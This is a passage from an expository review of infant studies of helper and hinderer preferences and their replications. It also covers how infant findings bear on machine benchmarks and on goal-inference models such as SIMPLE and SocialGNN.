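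He draws on the psychologist Tal Yarkoni's argument that researchers should sample stimuli as well as participants. Testing a thousand infants with one video is a weak basis for conclusions about helping in general because that video may be unusual, just as a single infant tested a thousand times may be unusual.

Suppose that across all reasonable helping shows, an average of 58% of infants would choose the Helper, but that the figure varies from show to show with a standard deviation of 8 points. The uncertainty in a study that uses one show has two parts:

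variance of the result = (variance between shows) / (number of shows) + (variance between infants) / (number of infants)

With one show and 302 infants, the standard deviation of the result is about 8.5 percentage points. A result of 49% or lower would occur about 15% of the time, even though infants prefer helpers on average. If all shows worked equally well, it would occur about once in 900 experiments. Testing 10,000 infants with the same show would reduce the standard deviation only to 8.0 points, while splitting the original 302 among ten shows would reduce it to 3.8.

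Whether shows really differ that much is an empirical question. Frank cites Holzmeister and colleagues, who examined why results differed in several large multi-laboratory projects and found that the procedure mattered a great deal and the population tested mattered little. In the first ManyBabies project, on infants' preference for the way adults talk to babies, different testing methods also gave quite different effects, and the population mattered less once age and native language were taken into account. The number of laboratories in ManyBabies 4 therefore protects well against an unusual sample of infants, but that seems to be a smaller danger than an unusual procedure.

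The simple display was a deliberate choice. In *Simplicity and validity in infant research*, Kominsky, Lucca and colleagues (2022), including Frank and Hamlin, defend the use of animated shapes and puppets to study ideas such as causality and prosociality. Critics doubt that such displays convey these ideas to infants, and ask why researchers don't show something closer to everyday life. Kominsky and colleagues answer that simple displays give the experimenter more control and so allow more precise conclusions. Real people helping differ from real people hindering in tone of voice, facial expression and much else. With a wooden circle, the experimenter can remove the eyes and the self-propelled movement while leaving the pushes much the same. The drawback is that the display is unlike anything in an infant's life. Kominsky and colleagues accept that concerns about validity have a basis, but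 reject dismissing a study on those grounds alone.

This defence limits what anyone can say about the null result. A psychologist who accepted the hill show as a valid test when infants chose the Helper can't reject it as artificial because infants in the replication showed no preference. However, random choice may mean that infants picked up nothing from the display, which a strong preference would rule out. Researchers therefore need a separate check of whether infants understood the show, and it has to be in place before the choices are known.

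### Whether any null result could survive the argument

Frank's argument is dangerous because someone could use it to explain away every failure. If the laboratories slowed the videos down and again found no preference, a defender could say that the colours might be wrong or the hill too steep. No finite number of failures can refute the claim that some helping show would make infants prefer the Helper.

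The claim that infants prefer helpers is more useful if some result could refute it. Suppose psychologists agreed on a range of shows that adults readily recognise as helping, with different goals, characters and speeds, and drew 20 of them at random. If infants showed no preference across the 20, it would no longer make sense to blame the stimuli, because the sample would represent the kind of event the theory is about. Frank's argument therefore defends the claim against one null result from one set of videos, but not against a null result from a well-designed study of many. The argument also suggests what to test next. If speed is the suspected problem, the same laboratories can show infants a fast version and a slow one.

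The stimulus-sampling argument applies to positive results too. Infants in the main 2007 experiment also saw only one show, so that result is no better a basis for claiming that infants respond to helping in general than the ManyBabies result is for denying it. Anyone who discounts the null result because it came from one show has to discount the original equally, along with the suggestion that it revealed a foundation of moral thought.

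Attributing the null result to the videos also weakens the theory. Specialists, including the researcher who knew the hill show best, designed the ManyBabies 4 videos to elicit the preference and expected them to work. If infants need a kind of display that these experts couldn't identify in advance, their preference for helpers must be easily lost. Help in everyday life varies far more than the hill show does, and infants seldom see it several times with a clear view of the goal. Frank admits that this isn't a very positive conclusion. He keeps both explanations open, which seems right, though each carefully prepared show that fails makes the stimulus explanation harder to maintain.

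### A positive average and a large null

Many other studies have found that infants prefer prosocial characters. The updated meta-analysis *Infants' Social Evaluations Revisited* combined 181 results from 4,036 infants aged up to 32 months and put this preference at 64%, with an uncertainty range of 61% to 68%. It covers both infants' choices by hand and their looking times, and it includes comforting and fair sharing as well as helping.

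The two figures differ partly because one is an average over many kinds of good and bad behaviour, while the other is the result for one version of the hill show. Both would be correct if giving and taking produced a strong preference and pushing a circle up a hill produced none.

A meta-analysis can also give a large study surprisingly little weight. When results differ more than chance would explain, the usual method assumes that the true effect varies from study to study. A large study then estimates its own effect very precisely, but it is still only one sample from the range of true effects. Under the earlier assumption that true rates vary between shows with a standard deviation of 8 points, a study of 302 infants gets only about three times the weight of a study of 16, despite having 19 times as many participants. If 180 small studies averaged 64%, adding the ManyBabies result would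 lower the average by only about 0.2 points, even if the large study was right and many of the small ones were biased.

Publication bias may have inflated some of the published effects. In the updated analysis, studies with larger samples reported smaller effects, as publication bias would predict, although the analysis detected no such bias. Margoni and Surian had found signs of it in 2018. The pattern could also have another cause. For example, researchers who recruit many infants may tend to use methods that are easier to run and less engaging.

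Live shows also produced larger effects than films when infants chose by hand, according to *Prosocial evaluation* (Tan, 2024), an earlier analysis of 217 results from 70 papers. ManyBabies 4 used films, which may explain part of its null result but not all of it, because Hamlin had obtained a strong preference with films, and Salvadori and colleagues had failed to find one with live puppets. Live performers may hold infants' attention better, or they may know which puppet is the Helper and unintentionally reveal it. A comparison between different studies can't separate these explanations.

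When infants chose by hand between a good and a bad character, Tan estimated that 58% preferred the good one, with a margin of error from 56% to 61%. Shows about helping produced smaller effects than shows about giving and taking. He calculated that a study would need 224 infants to have an 80% chance of detecting a 58% preference, far more than any study in his analysis had included. ManyBabies 4 had more than that number, with 302 infants in its social condition, and 58% lies outside the margin of error around its result. The two findings therefore still conflict, though less than the contrast between 64% and 49% suggests.

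Tan found a larger effect for looking times, which a study could detect with only 23 infants. But the difference between the two measures wasn't statistically significant, and the looking studies varied a good deal. Some measured how long infants looked at unexpected events, which isn't a measure of liking.

### Eleven-month-olds and the character that changed

The next notable success measured looking and used a different show. Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, tested infants at home over video calls. In a recorded puppet show, a bear dropped its ball and turned with open arms to a rabbit. One rabbit (the Helper) always rolled the ball back, and another (the Hinderer) always ran off with it. After eight events, the two rabbits appeared side by side for 30 seconds while a recorded voice asked "Who do you like?" Of 24 infants, 22 looked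 longer at the Helper, with average looking times of 10.1 seconds for the Helper and 6.6 seconds for the Hinderer.

The researchers had published their plan in advance, the person recording the infants' looking didn't know which rabbit was which, and no experimenter stood in the room to influence the choice. The study also found its effect using a film. It is therefore good evidence that these infants told the rabbits apart and that something about the Helper drew their attention. It is weaker evidence of liking, since infants look at things for many reasons, and the study had no nonsocial control to test whether a machine that returned the ball would have drawn the same attention. Independent laboratories had already had the most success with the ball show, so the result fits Frank's view that the choice of show matters, but it doesn't replicate the hill finding.

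In their second experiment, Woo and colleagues made one character inconsistent. The 48 infants saw one rabbit act the same way five times, while the other did the opposite four times and then switched. For example, one rabbit might take the ball every time, while the other returned it four times and took it on the fifth. Infants who kept a rough average should still have preferred the more helpful rabbit.

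The evidence that infants preferred the more helpful rabbit was mixed. They looked at it for 12.0 seconds on average and at the other for 9.6, a significant difference in the planned analysis. But that analysis treated the two looking times as independent, and an infant can't look at both rabbits at once. On average, infants spent 54% of their total looking time on the more helpful rabbit, which wasn't a significant preference. Only 27 of the 48 infants looked at it more than at the other. They also didn't look reliably longer when the rabbit changed its behaviour, so they may not have noticed the change.

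In the third experiment, the odd action came first and the four consistent ones followed. Of 69 infants, 35 looked more at the more helpful rabbit, almost exactly half. Woo and colleagues tentatively suggest that infants give more weight to what a character does first. That explanation is hardly needed, since 27 out of 48 and 35 out of 69 are too close to show that the order mattered.

These infants lost a strong preference after one exception in five. Woo and colleagues consider whether infants' social evaluation may simply be weak, which would also help explain the failed replications. But they point to other studies in which infants seemed to take account of what a character intended or knew, as long as each character behaved consistently. Perhaps conflicting acts by one individual are especially hard to combine. Woo and colleagues note that even four-year-olds in another study failed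 to distinguish inconsistent characters from consistent ones, although the children preferred characters who were always kind to those who were always unkind.

### Brain responses and newborns

Some researchers have tried to avoid having to interpret infants' reaches by recording electrical activity from their scalps (EEG). Most of this work used the hill show, but an experiment presented in 2025 used the box show. Infants had a larger P400, a response that researchers associate with social perception, when they saw hinderers than when they saw helpers. The Nc, a response associated with attention, didn't differ. These results repeated much of what earlier studies had found with the hill show, and they count against the idea that one character merely drew more of the infants' attention.

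The conclusion that the infants were responding socially depends on the P400 being a reliable sign of social processing, which is less certain than the difference in P400 responses. The same experiment found no sign that infants were more inclined to approach one character or avoid the other. If both findings hold, infants may distinguish helpers from hinderers without preferring either, in which case about half would choose the helper in a reaching test.

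Work with newborns raises the same issue. In 2025, Geraci, Surian, Tina and Hamlin reported that babies about five days old looked longer at helping than at hindering. Infants that young have had almost no chance to learn what help is, so the finding would support an early sensitivity to some feature of these events. But the babies were choosing which event to watch, not which character they liked, and at that age the feature could be a simple pattern of movement that usually accompanies help.

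## What the infant dispute means for tests of machines

Most machine results on helping and hindering, including those of the 2009 maze program, are based on adults' answers, so they would hold even if infants had no preference for helpers.

Researchers need infant evidence to claim that a model captures a core of human social thought that develops before language. If infants don't evaluate helpers, the model may still describe adults well, but nobody has shown that it describes something early or basic.

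Benchmarks derived from infant studies depend only partly on the infant findings. Their designers take an experiment in which infants looked longer at one ending than another, generate thousands of similar videos, and mark a machine right if it also rates that ending as more surprising. They use the infant result both to decide which answer is right and to justify calling the ability infant-like. Adults could supply the right answers instead, since they can say which ending is odd, but evidence that the ability is infant-like has to come from infants.

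### What the Helper knows

*The mentalistic basis of core social cognition* (Hamlin, Ullman and colleagues, 2013) provides the most direct link between infants' choices and a computer model. The researchers showed 90 ten-month-olds a lion puppet behind a wall with two openings. A toy duck lay in front of one opening and a flower in front of the other. The lion looked at both and grasped the same toy four times, even though the toys kept swapping places. Then doors closed off the openings, and the lion jumped but couldn't get over the wall. Two elephants took turns lifting a door for it. One always gave the lion access to the toy it had grasped before, and the other always gave it access to the other toy. The infants then chose between the elephants by hand.

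The elephants did the same thing in all three conditions, each with 30 infants. The conditions differed in whether the lion showed a preference and whether the elephants could know it. In one, the elephants watched the lion choose between the toys. In another, they were offstage while it chose. In the last, they watched, but only one toy was there, so the lion revealed no preference by grasping it.

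The model uses inverse planning, as the maze program did. An elephant may be helpful, hindering or neutral, and a helpful one wants the lion to get whatever the lion wants. In the model, an elephant infers what the lion prefers from what it has seen, just as an observer would. An elephant that saw the lion pick the duck four times concludes that the lion likes ducks. One that saw nothing can only guess, so lifting the correct door is no sign that it is helpful.

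Hamlin and colleagues made rival models by removing parts of the full model. If a model assumes the elephants always watched, their knowledge no longer matters. If it counts any toy the lion grasps as the lion's goal, whether the lion had a choice no longer matters. A cue-based rule such as "like whoever lets the lion repeat its earlier action" also predicts a preference in every condition. The simplest rival predicts random choice. A rule based on door-lifting alone would too, because both elephants lift doors.

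| Share choosing the elephant that gave access to the toy grasped earlier | Elephants saw the choice | Elephants were absent | Only one toy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| Model without the elephants' knowledge | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| Model in which any grasped toy is the goal | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Random choice | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Infants | 80% (24 of 30) | 47% (14 of 30) | 47% (14 of 30) |

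Only the full model matches the infants' pattern. The Bayes factors in its favour were 187 against the model without knowledge, about 247,000 against the model in which any grasped toy is the goal, and 254 against random choice. Because these figures depend on the exact percentages in the table, the researchers repeated the analysis, letting a predicted preference take any value from 50% to 100%. The factors fell to 5.8, 33.9 and 116.6.

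The figure of 5.8 matters most for the claim that infants consider what a Helper knows, and it is modest. It comes entirely from the 30 infants who saw the elephants arrive late, because the two models make the same predictions for the other conditions. If the elephants' absence made no difference, a gap as large as 24 against 14 would occur in about 1.5% of experiments.

The study avoided several problems of the 2007 hill show. No bounce or collision set one elephant apart, and the lion got a toy each time. Parents closed their eyes during the choice, and the experimenter who offered the puppets didn't know which was which. Another person watched the shows and tried to guess which elephant the puppeteer wanted the infant to choose, but her guesses didn't predict the infants' choices.

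However, one would also expect an even split if the infants had lost track of the elephants. Infants in the absent condition had less time to get to know the elephants, although they watched the events for about as long as the others. Schlingloff-Nemecz and her co-authors suggest that the infants may also have recognised unwitting help without coming to like whoever gave it. Hamlin and colleagues themselves note that much older children often struggle to take mental states into account in moral judgments.

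### How far later null results weaken the study

ManyBabies 4 used the hill show, so it didn't test whether infants prefer an elephant that knowingly helps a lion, but its null result makes any strong preference for helpers more surprising. Tan's 2024 analysis estimated that infants choose the helper 58% of the time when they choose by hand. If that were the true rate for the lion show, 24 or more of 30 infants would choose the Helper in only about 1 in 100 experiments. Either the lion show works unusually well or the study that used it overestimated the preference.

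Suppose someone concludes from the hill result that random choice is ten times as likely as the full model. A Bayes factor of 116.6 in favor of the full model would still make it about 12 times as likely as random choice. But the same person may also doubt that ten-month-olds reason about what one puppet knows of another's wishes, and so start out thinking the model without knowledge is six times as likely as the full model. A Bayes factor of 5.8 in favor of the full model would then leave the two about equally likely.

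Both calculations assume that the study would have been published whatever it found, which is doubtful in a field with signs of publication bias. The lion experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that these infants distinguished the elephants by more than their movements, but weak evidence that they considered the elephants' knowledge. It needs a large independent replication before anyone can use it to claim that a machine shares an early human capacity.

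### Benchmarks about goals and efficient action

Two benchmarks from 2021 take their tasks from infant research, but neither includes a Helper or a false belief. In both, a machine watches an agent behave consistently and then sees a new ending. The machine is right if the inconsistent ending is more surprising than the consistent one, with surprise usually measured by how much the ending differs from the machine's prediction.

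*AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021) uses four kinds of scene based on infant studies. One follows Amanda Woodward's 1998 study, in which infants of five and nine months saw a hand repeatedly reach for a ball instead of a bear. The infants looked longer when the hand later reached to the ball's old place and took the bear, as if they had expected it to go for the ball. Another follows a 1995 study by György Gergely and colleagues, in which a small circle jumped over an obstacle to reach a big one. Twelve-month-olds looked longer when the small circle kept jumping after the obstacle had gone. The other two follow studies in which infants inferred a hidden obstacle from an agent's detour, and how much an agent wanted something from its effort.

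Shu and colleagues also asked 300 adults to rate how surprising the endings were in a sample of 240 test trials. The average rating was always higher for the ending marked as surprising. Individual adults ranked the two endings correctly about 91% of the time. AGENT's answers would therefore remain sound even if none of the infant studies behind them replicated, though it would no longer be clear that the answers describe infants.

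Infant research also gave AGENT the method of varying scenes so that a simple cue can't produce the right answer every time. A neural network trained on all the scene types scored 90%, close to the human figure. On goal preferences, it got every trial right in the two types where the agent always avoided the harder obstacle, but only 57% and 67% in the others. It had evidently learned to predict that the agent would avoid the obstacle. When the researchers tested it on scene types left out of its training, its overall score fell to 65%, while an inverse planning program with a physics simulator scored 94%. Both models received the exact positions of the objects, so these scores don't show how well they would have done from video alone.

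*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) uses videos of simple shapes moving around a grid seen from above. Its answers come from studies of infants about 5 to 16 months old. One task draws on a finding that 12-month-olds understand pulling a cloth as a way to get the toy on it, but replaces the cloth with a key that removes a barrier. In 2021 the researchers hadn't yet shown these videos to infants, so they were assuming that the findings would carry over from hands and puppets to shapes without eyes.

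Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023), in *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, checked that assumption with 11-month-olds, who watched at home over video calls. The first experiment used two tasks, with 24 infants in each, and the infants looked longer at the surprising ending in both. A second, preregistered experiment used all six tasks, with 47 to 49 infants in each.

| Task | Ending the infants might find surprising | Did they look longer at it? |
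|---|---|---|
| Goal object | Agent goes to the old place, where the other object now is | Yes (p = 0.049) |
| Two agents | The original agent, not a new one, takes the other object | No (p = 0.071, in the opposite direction) |
| Blocked goal | Agent takes the other object although it could reach its usual one | No (p = 0.891) |
| Efficient agent | Agent takes a needlessly long path | Yes (p = 0.008) |
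| Previously inefficient agent | Agent takes a needlessly long path again | No (p = 0.119) |
| Key and barrier | Agent fetches the key although it no longer needs it | No (p = 0.853) |

The infants showed the expected surprise only in the two tasks that had already worked. The evidence for the goal-object task is fairly weak, because the result was barely significant in both experiments. Earlier studies disagreed about what infants expect of a previously inefficient agent, and here the infants' responses to that agent didn't differ reliably from their responses to the efficient one.

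Stojnić and colleagues offer possible explanations for the failures, including that barriers moved between the early videos and the test and that the infants had no experience with the key. The new agent also appeared only in the ending that was supposed to be unsurprising, and it may have attracted attention because it was new. These explanations are plausible, and the original findings may still be right. But a machine with a perfect score on the benchmark is not responding as these infants did.

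Stojnić and colleagues measured how far each neural network's pattern of surprise was from the infants' across the six tasks. The distances ranged from 0.297 to 0.492. A hypothetical observer equally surprised by both endings in every task would have been only 0.143 away, closer than any of the networks, despite understanding nothing. This is because the infants themselves distinguished little between the endings in most tasks.

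The networks made mistakes that the infants didn't. In the 2021 tests, they scored between 26% and 48% on the goal-object task, where guessing would give 50%. Two of them usually predicted that the agent would go to the nearer object, and the third expected it to return to the same place. These were small networks trained only on the benchmark's own videos, so their failures provide little evidence about current models. Hein and Diepold found in *Comparing Intuitions about Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions* that a video transformer, a newer kind of network, matched the infants more closely, but it also made revealing errors.

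Researchers can test whether a model resembles children by comparing it with children directly. *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany, using wrong answers as well as right ones. On stories about beliefs and emotions, larger models best matched the answers of higher-scoring children, and the smallest models matched those of lower-scoring children. A model can therefore become less like a young child as it becomes more accurate.

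An infant finding can also shape a machine experiment without affecting its main result. Treger and Ullman (2025), in *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning*, trained networks to predict where an actor would go next. (This is Shimon Ullman, not Tomer Ullman of the maze study.) Following Woodward, they made people and animals pursue the same object as before, while things such as suitcases returned to the same place. A network that also received the label "animate" or "inanimate" soon made perfect predictions. With the smaller training set, a network without the labels reached only about 80%. But the labels should have helped as much if suitcases had pursued objects and people had returned to places, so the advantage doesn't depend on what infants expect. Infants' expectations do matter to the claim that the labelled network learns as infants do.

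### Benchmarks about false belief

*BABYREASONINGBENCH* (Dhole, 2026) turns 19 tasks from developmental psychology into written multiple-choice questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 11 questions for each task, and Dhole checked them. Several of the tasks are about false belief, but none is about choosing between a Helper and a Hinderer.

Most of these come from research on preschoolers, who get much better at such questions between the ages of three and five. One comes from a 2005 study by Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon, in which 15-month-olds looked longer when a person's search didn't fit her false belief about where an object was. That finding is much less secure, because other laboratories have failed to repeat several results of this kind. Woo (2022), in *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs*, cites reviews that consider the evidence for such an early understanding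 "fragile at best".

Dhole tested two small language models trained on text that included speech to children. The one with less training data answered 9 of the 11 questions based on the infant study correctly, and the other answered 10. On the best-known preschool task, where Sally looks for an object that Anne has moved, both got 7 right. These scores don't establish that the models, like children, manage the infant version first, because each task has only 11 questions and the written version requires language. The infant task's main attraction was that it required none. Dhole acknowledges that some of the tasks may work better with pictures, and that most are trivial for leading models.

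The correct answers don't depend on the infant study. A person who didn't see an object move should look where she left it, regardless of what 15-month-olds expect. If the 2005 finding is wrong, the questions still test whether a model can follow a false belief, but a high score doesn't justify comparing the model with an infant.

The large collaborative project ManyBabies 2 hasn't yet produced a false-belief result. Its latest paper, Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025), *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, covers the simpler distinction between knowledge and ignorance. The researchers recorded where 703 adults and 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months looked in anticipation of an agent's next action. The adults' looks differed depending on whether the agent knew the relevant fact. The toddlers' looks didn't differ in the predicted way, although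 toddlers in the pilot studies had anticipated actions from an agent's goal.

In *Some thoughts on ManyBabies 4*, Frank mentioned that a preliminary analysis of ManyBabies 2 had found the predicted effect and an unexpected, even larger effect in the control condition. Schuwerk and colleagues don't know whether the toddlers didn't understand ignorance or understood it but didn't show it in where they looked. They leave false belief to future research.

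ManyBabies 2 may be more relevant to the lion experiment than the hill replication is. The full model fits only if ten-month-olds distinguish an elephant that knows what the lion wants from one that doesn't. In ManyBabies 2, toddlers at least seven months older didn't clearly make a similar distinction, although that study measured anticipatory looks and the lion experiment measured a choice between characters. Woo argues that beliefs matter more when one agent's act affects another. Throwing away a bag that contains someone's lunch is cruel if you know what is in it, but an honest mistake if you think it is empty. Infants might therefore pay more attention to what a Helper knows than to what a lone agent knows, but the lion experiment is too small to establish that.

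### Why doubts about helping don't extend to efficient action

Infants' expectation that an agent will take the shortest path is different from the preference between characters they show by reaching for a Helper. Baillargeon, Scott and Bian (2016) review infants' understanding of goals, knowledge and false beliefs as separate topics, and each needs its own evidence.

Infants can recognise a goal without caring who helps with it, so the lack of a preference in ManyBabies 4 is little reason to doubt that they expect efficient action. Doubts about whether infants recognise goals would give more reason to doubt that they like the Helper for helping, because they would have to recognise the goal to do so.

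The evidence for that expectation is also better. Infants showed it in both 2023 experiments, with an unfamiliar overhead view and shapes that had no faces or limbs. Earlier studies had found it with people, puppets and animations. Some doubt remains, because much of this work also relies on looking times and small samples. McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, conclude from a decade of ManyBabies projects that some infant findings replicate well and others don't, and that larger samples can't fix every weakness in the methods.

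Designers of inverse planning programs can therefore reasonably say that infants seem to expect agents to act efficiently, an assumption also built into the programs. The lion experiment is the direct evidence for the further claim that infants represent agents whose goals depend on what others want, and judge those agents by what the agents know.

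## Whether machines can match the labels without inferring goals

An inverse planning program has a built-in assumption that agents act efficiently, but a neural network has it only if it was learned from the training examples. If a network without this assumption gives the same answers as people, those answers may not require reasoning about goals.

Researchers have compared both kinds of program on PHASE, a set of 500 animations in the style of the 1944 film. Netanyahu, Shu and colleagues generated the clips for *PHASE* (2021) with a planning program and a physics engine. Each clip shows two agents on a flat surface with walls, round objects and four coloured landmarks. The agents differ in size and strength, and each sees only what lies in a cone in front of it. An agent may want to move an object to a landmark, to reach or get away from the other agent, or to help or hinder it. In one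 clip, a weak agent struggles with a pink object until the other agent comes to help. In another, one agent takes an object that the other is moving.

To check that the behaviour looked natural, Netanyahu and colleagues had people steer the agents through matched scenes. Viewers rated, on a scale of 1 to 5, how likely humans were to behave like the agents. The human-steered clips averaged 4.06 and the generated ones 3.98.

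### How SIMPLE explains a clip

Netanyahu and colleagues also built an inverse planning program called SIMPLE. It starts with 15 guesses about a clip. Each guess covers what both agents want, whether either is helping or hindering the other, and how strong they are. SIMPLE then works out what agents like that would do and uses the physics engine to simulate the result. It scores each guess by how closely the simulated paths follow the real ones:

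likelihood of the paths given a guess = exp(−β × total distance between simulated and real paths)

With β at 0.05, the published setting, a guess whose paths are off by 40 units in total is about 20 times as likely as one that is off by 100, since e^(0.05 × 60) = e^3 ≈ 20. SIMPLE next picks a short stretch of the clip, favouring stretches where the simulation matched the clip poorly, and makes a new guess based on that stretch. It tends to keep the new guess if it fits better. After six rounds, it adds up the support for each goal and each relation.

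SIMPLE's guesses come partly from visible cues, since it is more likely to propose a goal if the agent ended up near it or moved towards it. It therefore uses cues to propose goals and simulation to select between them, much like the mixed model that best predicted people's guesses in the block-stacking game.

In *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics*, Ying, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to judge the 100 test clips, with 20 people per clip. Participants chose one of 36 goals for each agent and labelled the pair's relation as friendly, neutral or adversarial. On average, they identified 89% of the relations and 78% of the goals correctly. They also agreed closely with each other, with split-half correlations of 0.96 for relations and 0.92 for goals.

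SIMPLE's answers correlated with people's at 0.78 for relations and 0.82 for goals. The correlations were below 0.6 for all three comparison models: a neural network called SocialGNN, Google's general-purpose model Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a version of inverse planning without the physics.

The version without physics also infers goals, but it scored poorly. It uses only simple facts, such as whether an agent is touching an object or an object is on a landmark, so it couldn't determine, for instance, whether an agent was strong enough to push an object to a landmark. When the agents had independent goals, it was good at classifying their relation as neutral, but it identified only 35% of their goals. A model can therefore reason about goals and still fail to match people's judgments because it lacks other knowledge.

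Gemini 2.5 Pro may also have lacked some of the information that people had. People completed a tutorial and a quiz on how the agents worked. Gemini got a written description of the scene that mentioned walls and the weight of large objects, but not the agents' limited field of view. The model is also several generations old, so its score is a poor guide to what models can do in late 2026.

### Agreement that comes from being right

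People usually judge these clips correctly, so any model that finds the correct answers will agree with them, whatever method it uses. SIMPLE's correlations with human judgments therefore don't by themselves show that it judges the clips as people do.

Ying and colleagues calculated the correlation for goals over 7,200 probabilities, one for each of the 36 goals for each of two agents in 100 clips. If 78% of people chose the correct goal in every case and the other 22% all chose the same wrong one, a list of the correct answers, made without any model, would correlate with people's answers at 0.96. If people were instead unanimous in every case but wrong in 22% of cases, the list would correlate at 0.77. SIMPLE's correlation of 0.82 could therefore come largely from its accuracy.

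SIMPLE also has an unusual advantage in finding the correct answers, because it explains each clip with the same planner and physics engine that produced it. With those rules built in, it needs almost no training, unlike the neural networks. Ying and colleagues stress that it needs none, although they did train a small component on PHASE clips to estimate the agents' strength.

People didn't have those rules, so their accuracy shows that the planner's agents behave as people expect agents to. This supports the idea that people assume something like efficient planning, but it doesn't show that another machine with the same score makes that assumption.

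The same difficulty affects a study of a wider range of social behaviour. In *Incorporating Rich Social Interactions Into MDPs*, Tejwani, Kuo and colleagues (2021) extended the decision problems used in inverse planning so that an agent's reward can depend on what it thinks another agent wants, including what that agent wants for it. Their "Social MDPs" cover cooperation and conflict, which correspond to helping and hindering, as well as competition, coercion and exchange.

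The researchers used the model to generate 72 scenarios in which two robots move around a grid and push an axe, a log or a water bucket to a tree or a construction site. Twelve people watched all 72 and rated how confident they were that each kind of interaction was taking place. The researchers then tested the Social MDP, the 2009 inverse planning program and a cue-based model on the same scenarios.

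| Share of interactions identified correctly | People | Social MDP | Inverse planning (2009) | Cue-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 93% | 85% | 76% | 46% |
| Conflict | 95% | 85% | 78% | 43% |
| Competition | 62% | 47% | 26% | 13% |
| Coercion | 72% | 65% | 28% | 16% |
| Exchange | 88% | 81% | 20% | 8% |
| Overall | 82% | 73% | 46% | 25% |

The Social MDP and the 2009 program differ by only 7 to 9 points on helping and hindering. The overall gap is larger because the 2009 program cannot represent the other three interactions and did badly on them. Both programs did far better than the cue-based model on cooperation and conflict, which fits the 2009 results.

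The Social MDP's confidence correlated with people's at 0.784 overall, 0.86 for cooperation and 0.84 for conflict. Since it also generated the scenarios, this result has the same weakness as SIMPLE's. Even so, people identified the interactions in those scenarios better than the model did. In one scenario, people saw no social interaction, while the Social MDP assigned about 60% confidence to competition between the robots.

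### A network with no built-in goals

A cue-based model that adds up distances and speeds is a weak alternative to goal inference. Malik and Isik (2023), in *Relational visual representations underlie human social interaction recognition*, built a stronger one, the original SocialGNN. For each frame of a PHASE clip, SocialGNN receives the positions of the walls and landmarks, along with a graph. Each point in the graph represents an agent or object, with its position, speed, direction and size, and a line joins any two that are touching. The network combines this information from frame to frame, then classifies the clip as friendly, neutral or adversarial. It has no built-in list of goals or built-in way to simulate what the agents might do.

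Malik and Isik collected ratings from 308 people and trained SocialGNN on them. They repeatedly split the 400 standard clips into 300 for training and 100 for testing. SocialGNN matched the majority rating more often than SIMPLE did, and nearly as often as individual raters did. A similar network without the graph did worse, even when its input included which things were touching.

The result changed on the other 100 PHASE clips, which have new layouts and goals. SIMPLE matched the majority rating more often than SocialGNN, although SocialGNN again came close to the level of agreement between people. SIMPLE needed thousands of times as much computing power as SocialGNN.

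Malik and Isik also examined which clips each model treated as similar, and correlated that pattern with the pattern in people's ratings. They then calculated how much of each model's match remained after they removed what the other model could explain.

| Match with people's pattern of similarities | Standard clips | New layouts and goals |
|---|---|---|
| SocialGNN | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| SIMPLE | 0.25 | 0.51 |
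| SocialGNN, with SIMPLE's contribution removed | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| SIMPLE, with SocialGNN's contribution removed | 0.14 | 0.33 |

These results are the clearest evidence that a program's agreement with people on broad social labels doesn't by itself show whether it infers goals or matches patterns. Two very different programs matched people about equally well on the new clips, and each captured something the other missed. Malik and Isik suggest that people combine both strategies.

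The comparison isn't entirely fair, because only SocialGNN was trained on people's ratings, and those ratings don't follow directly from the agents' goals. Of the 296 clips in which neither agent had the goal of helping or hindering, people rated 200 as friendly or adversarial. If both agents want to take the blue ball to the green landmark, for example, people may see them as collaborating. SocialGNN can learn this pattern from the ratings. SIMPLE infers the goals and then applies a rule that counts agents with the same goal as friendly. Some of its disagreements with people may come from this rule rather than from mistakes about the goals.

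SocialGNN might also have learned to represent goals without being trained to. One way to check is to have a network identify goals as well as relations. In the original PHASE tests, Netanyahu and colleagues trained an older kind of network to do both. It identified the relation in 77% of the test clips but an agent's goal in only 40.5%, while SIMPLE scored 88% and 87%. Some gap is expected, because choosing among many goals is harder than choosing among three relations. But the network evidently got many relations right in clips where it failed to identify the agents' goals, which a test of relations alone would not have shown.

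### The tug-of-war clips

Ying and colleagues extended SocialGNN in the same way and found a more specific failure. In some PHASE clips, two agents hold the same object and try to drag it to different landmarks. SocialGNN got the relation wrong in every one of these clips, often classifying the agents' goals as collaborative. Two agents that hold an object and move along with it look much like two agents carrying it together.

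The published percentages suggest that there were only 11 competing clips. Even so, a model guessing at random among three relations would get all 11 wrong only about once in 86 attempts, so SocialGNN was probably relying on a cue that usually works but fails on these clips.

These 11 clips are a real counterpart to the ten conflicting clips in the imaginary test of 100. A network that got all 11 wrong and everything else right would still score 89%.

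Malik and Isik's earlier version did well on relations in the same set of new clips, so the failure may not apply to every version of the network. Ying and colleagues trained theirs to name goals and relations together, which may have made it worse at relations. Their paper gives the number of training clips as 500 in one place and 320 in another. If the network trained on all 500, it would have already seen the test clips, which would make its failure even more surprising.

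SIMPLE got the relation right in 91% of the competing clips, but it identified only 59% of the agents' goals, compared with 76% for people. In one clip, a red agent and a green agent want to take a blue circle to different landmarks, and the green agent steals it. SIMPLE correctly inferred the red agent's goal. But it inferred that the green agent might be trying to keep the circle away from the red agent's landmark, when the green agent wanted the circle for itself.

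An agent that blocks another out of spite and one that wants the same object are both "adversarial", so SIMPLE could give the correct label while inferring the wrong motive. A correct label doesn't guarantee that a program has inferred the right goal, even if the program certainly infers goals.

### What simple geometry can predict

PHASE was designed so that goals would matter. Judgments about real people in ordinary videos may depend less on goals, and researchers have tested many more models on such videos.

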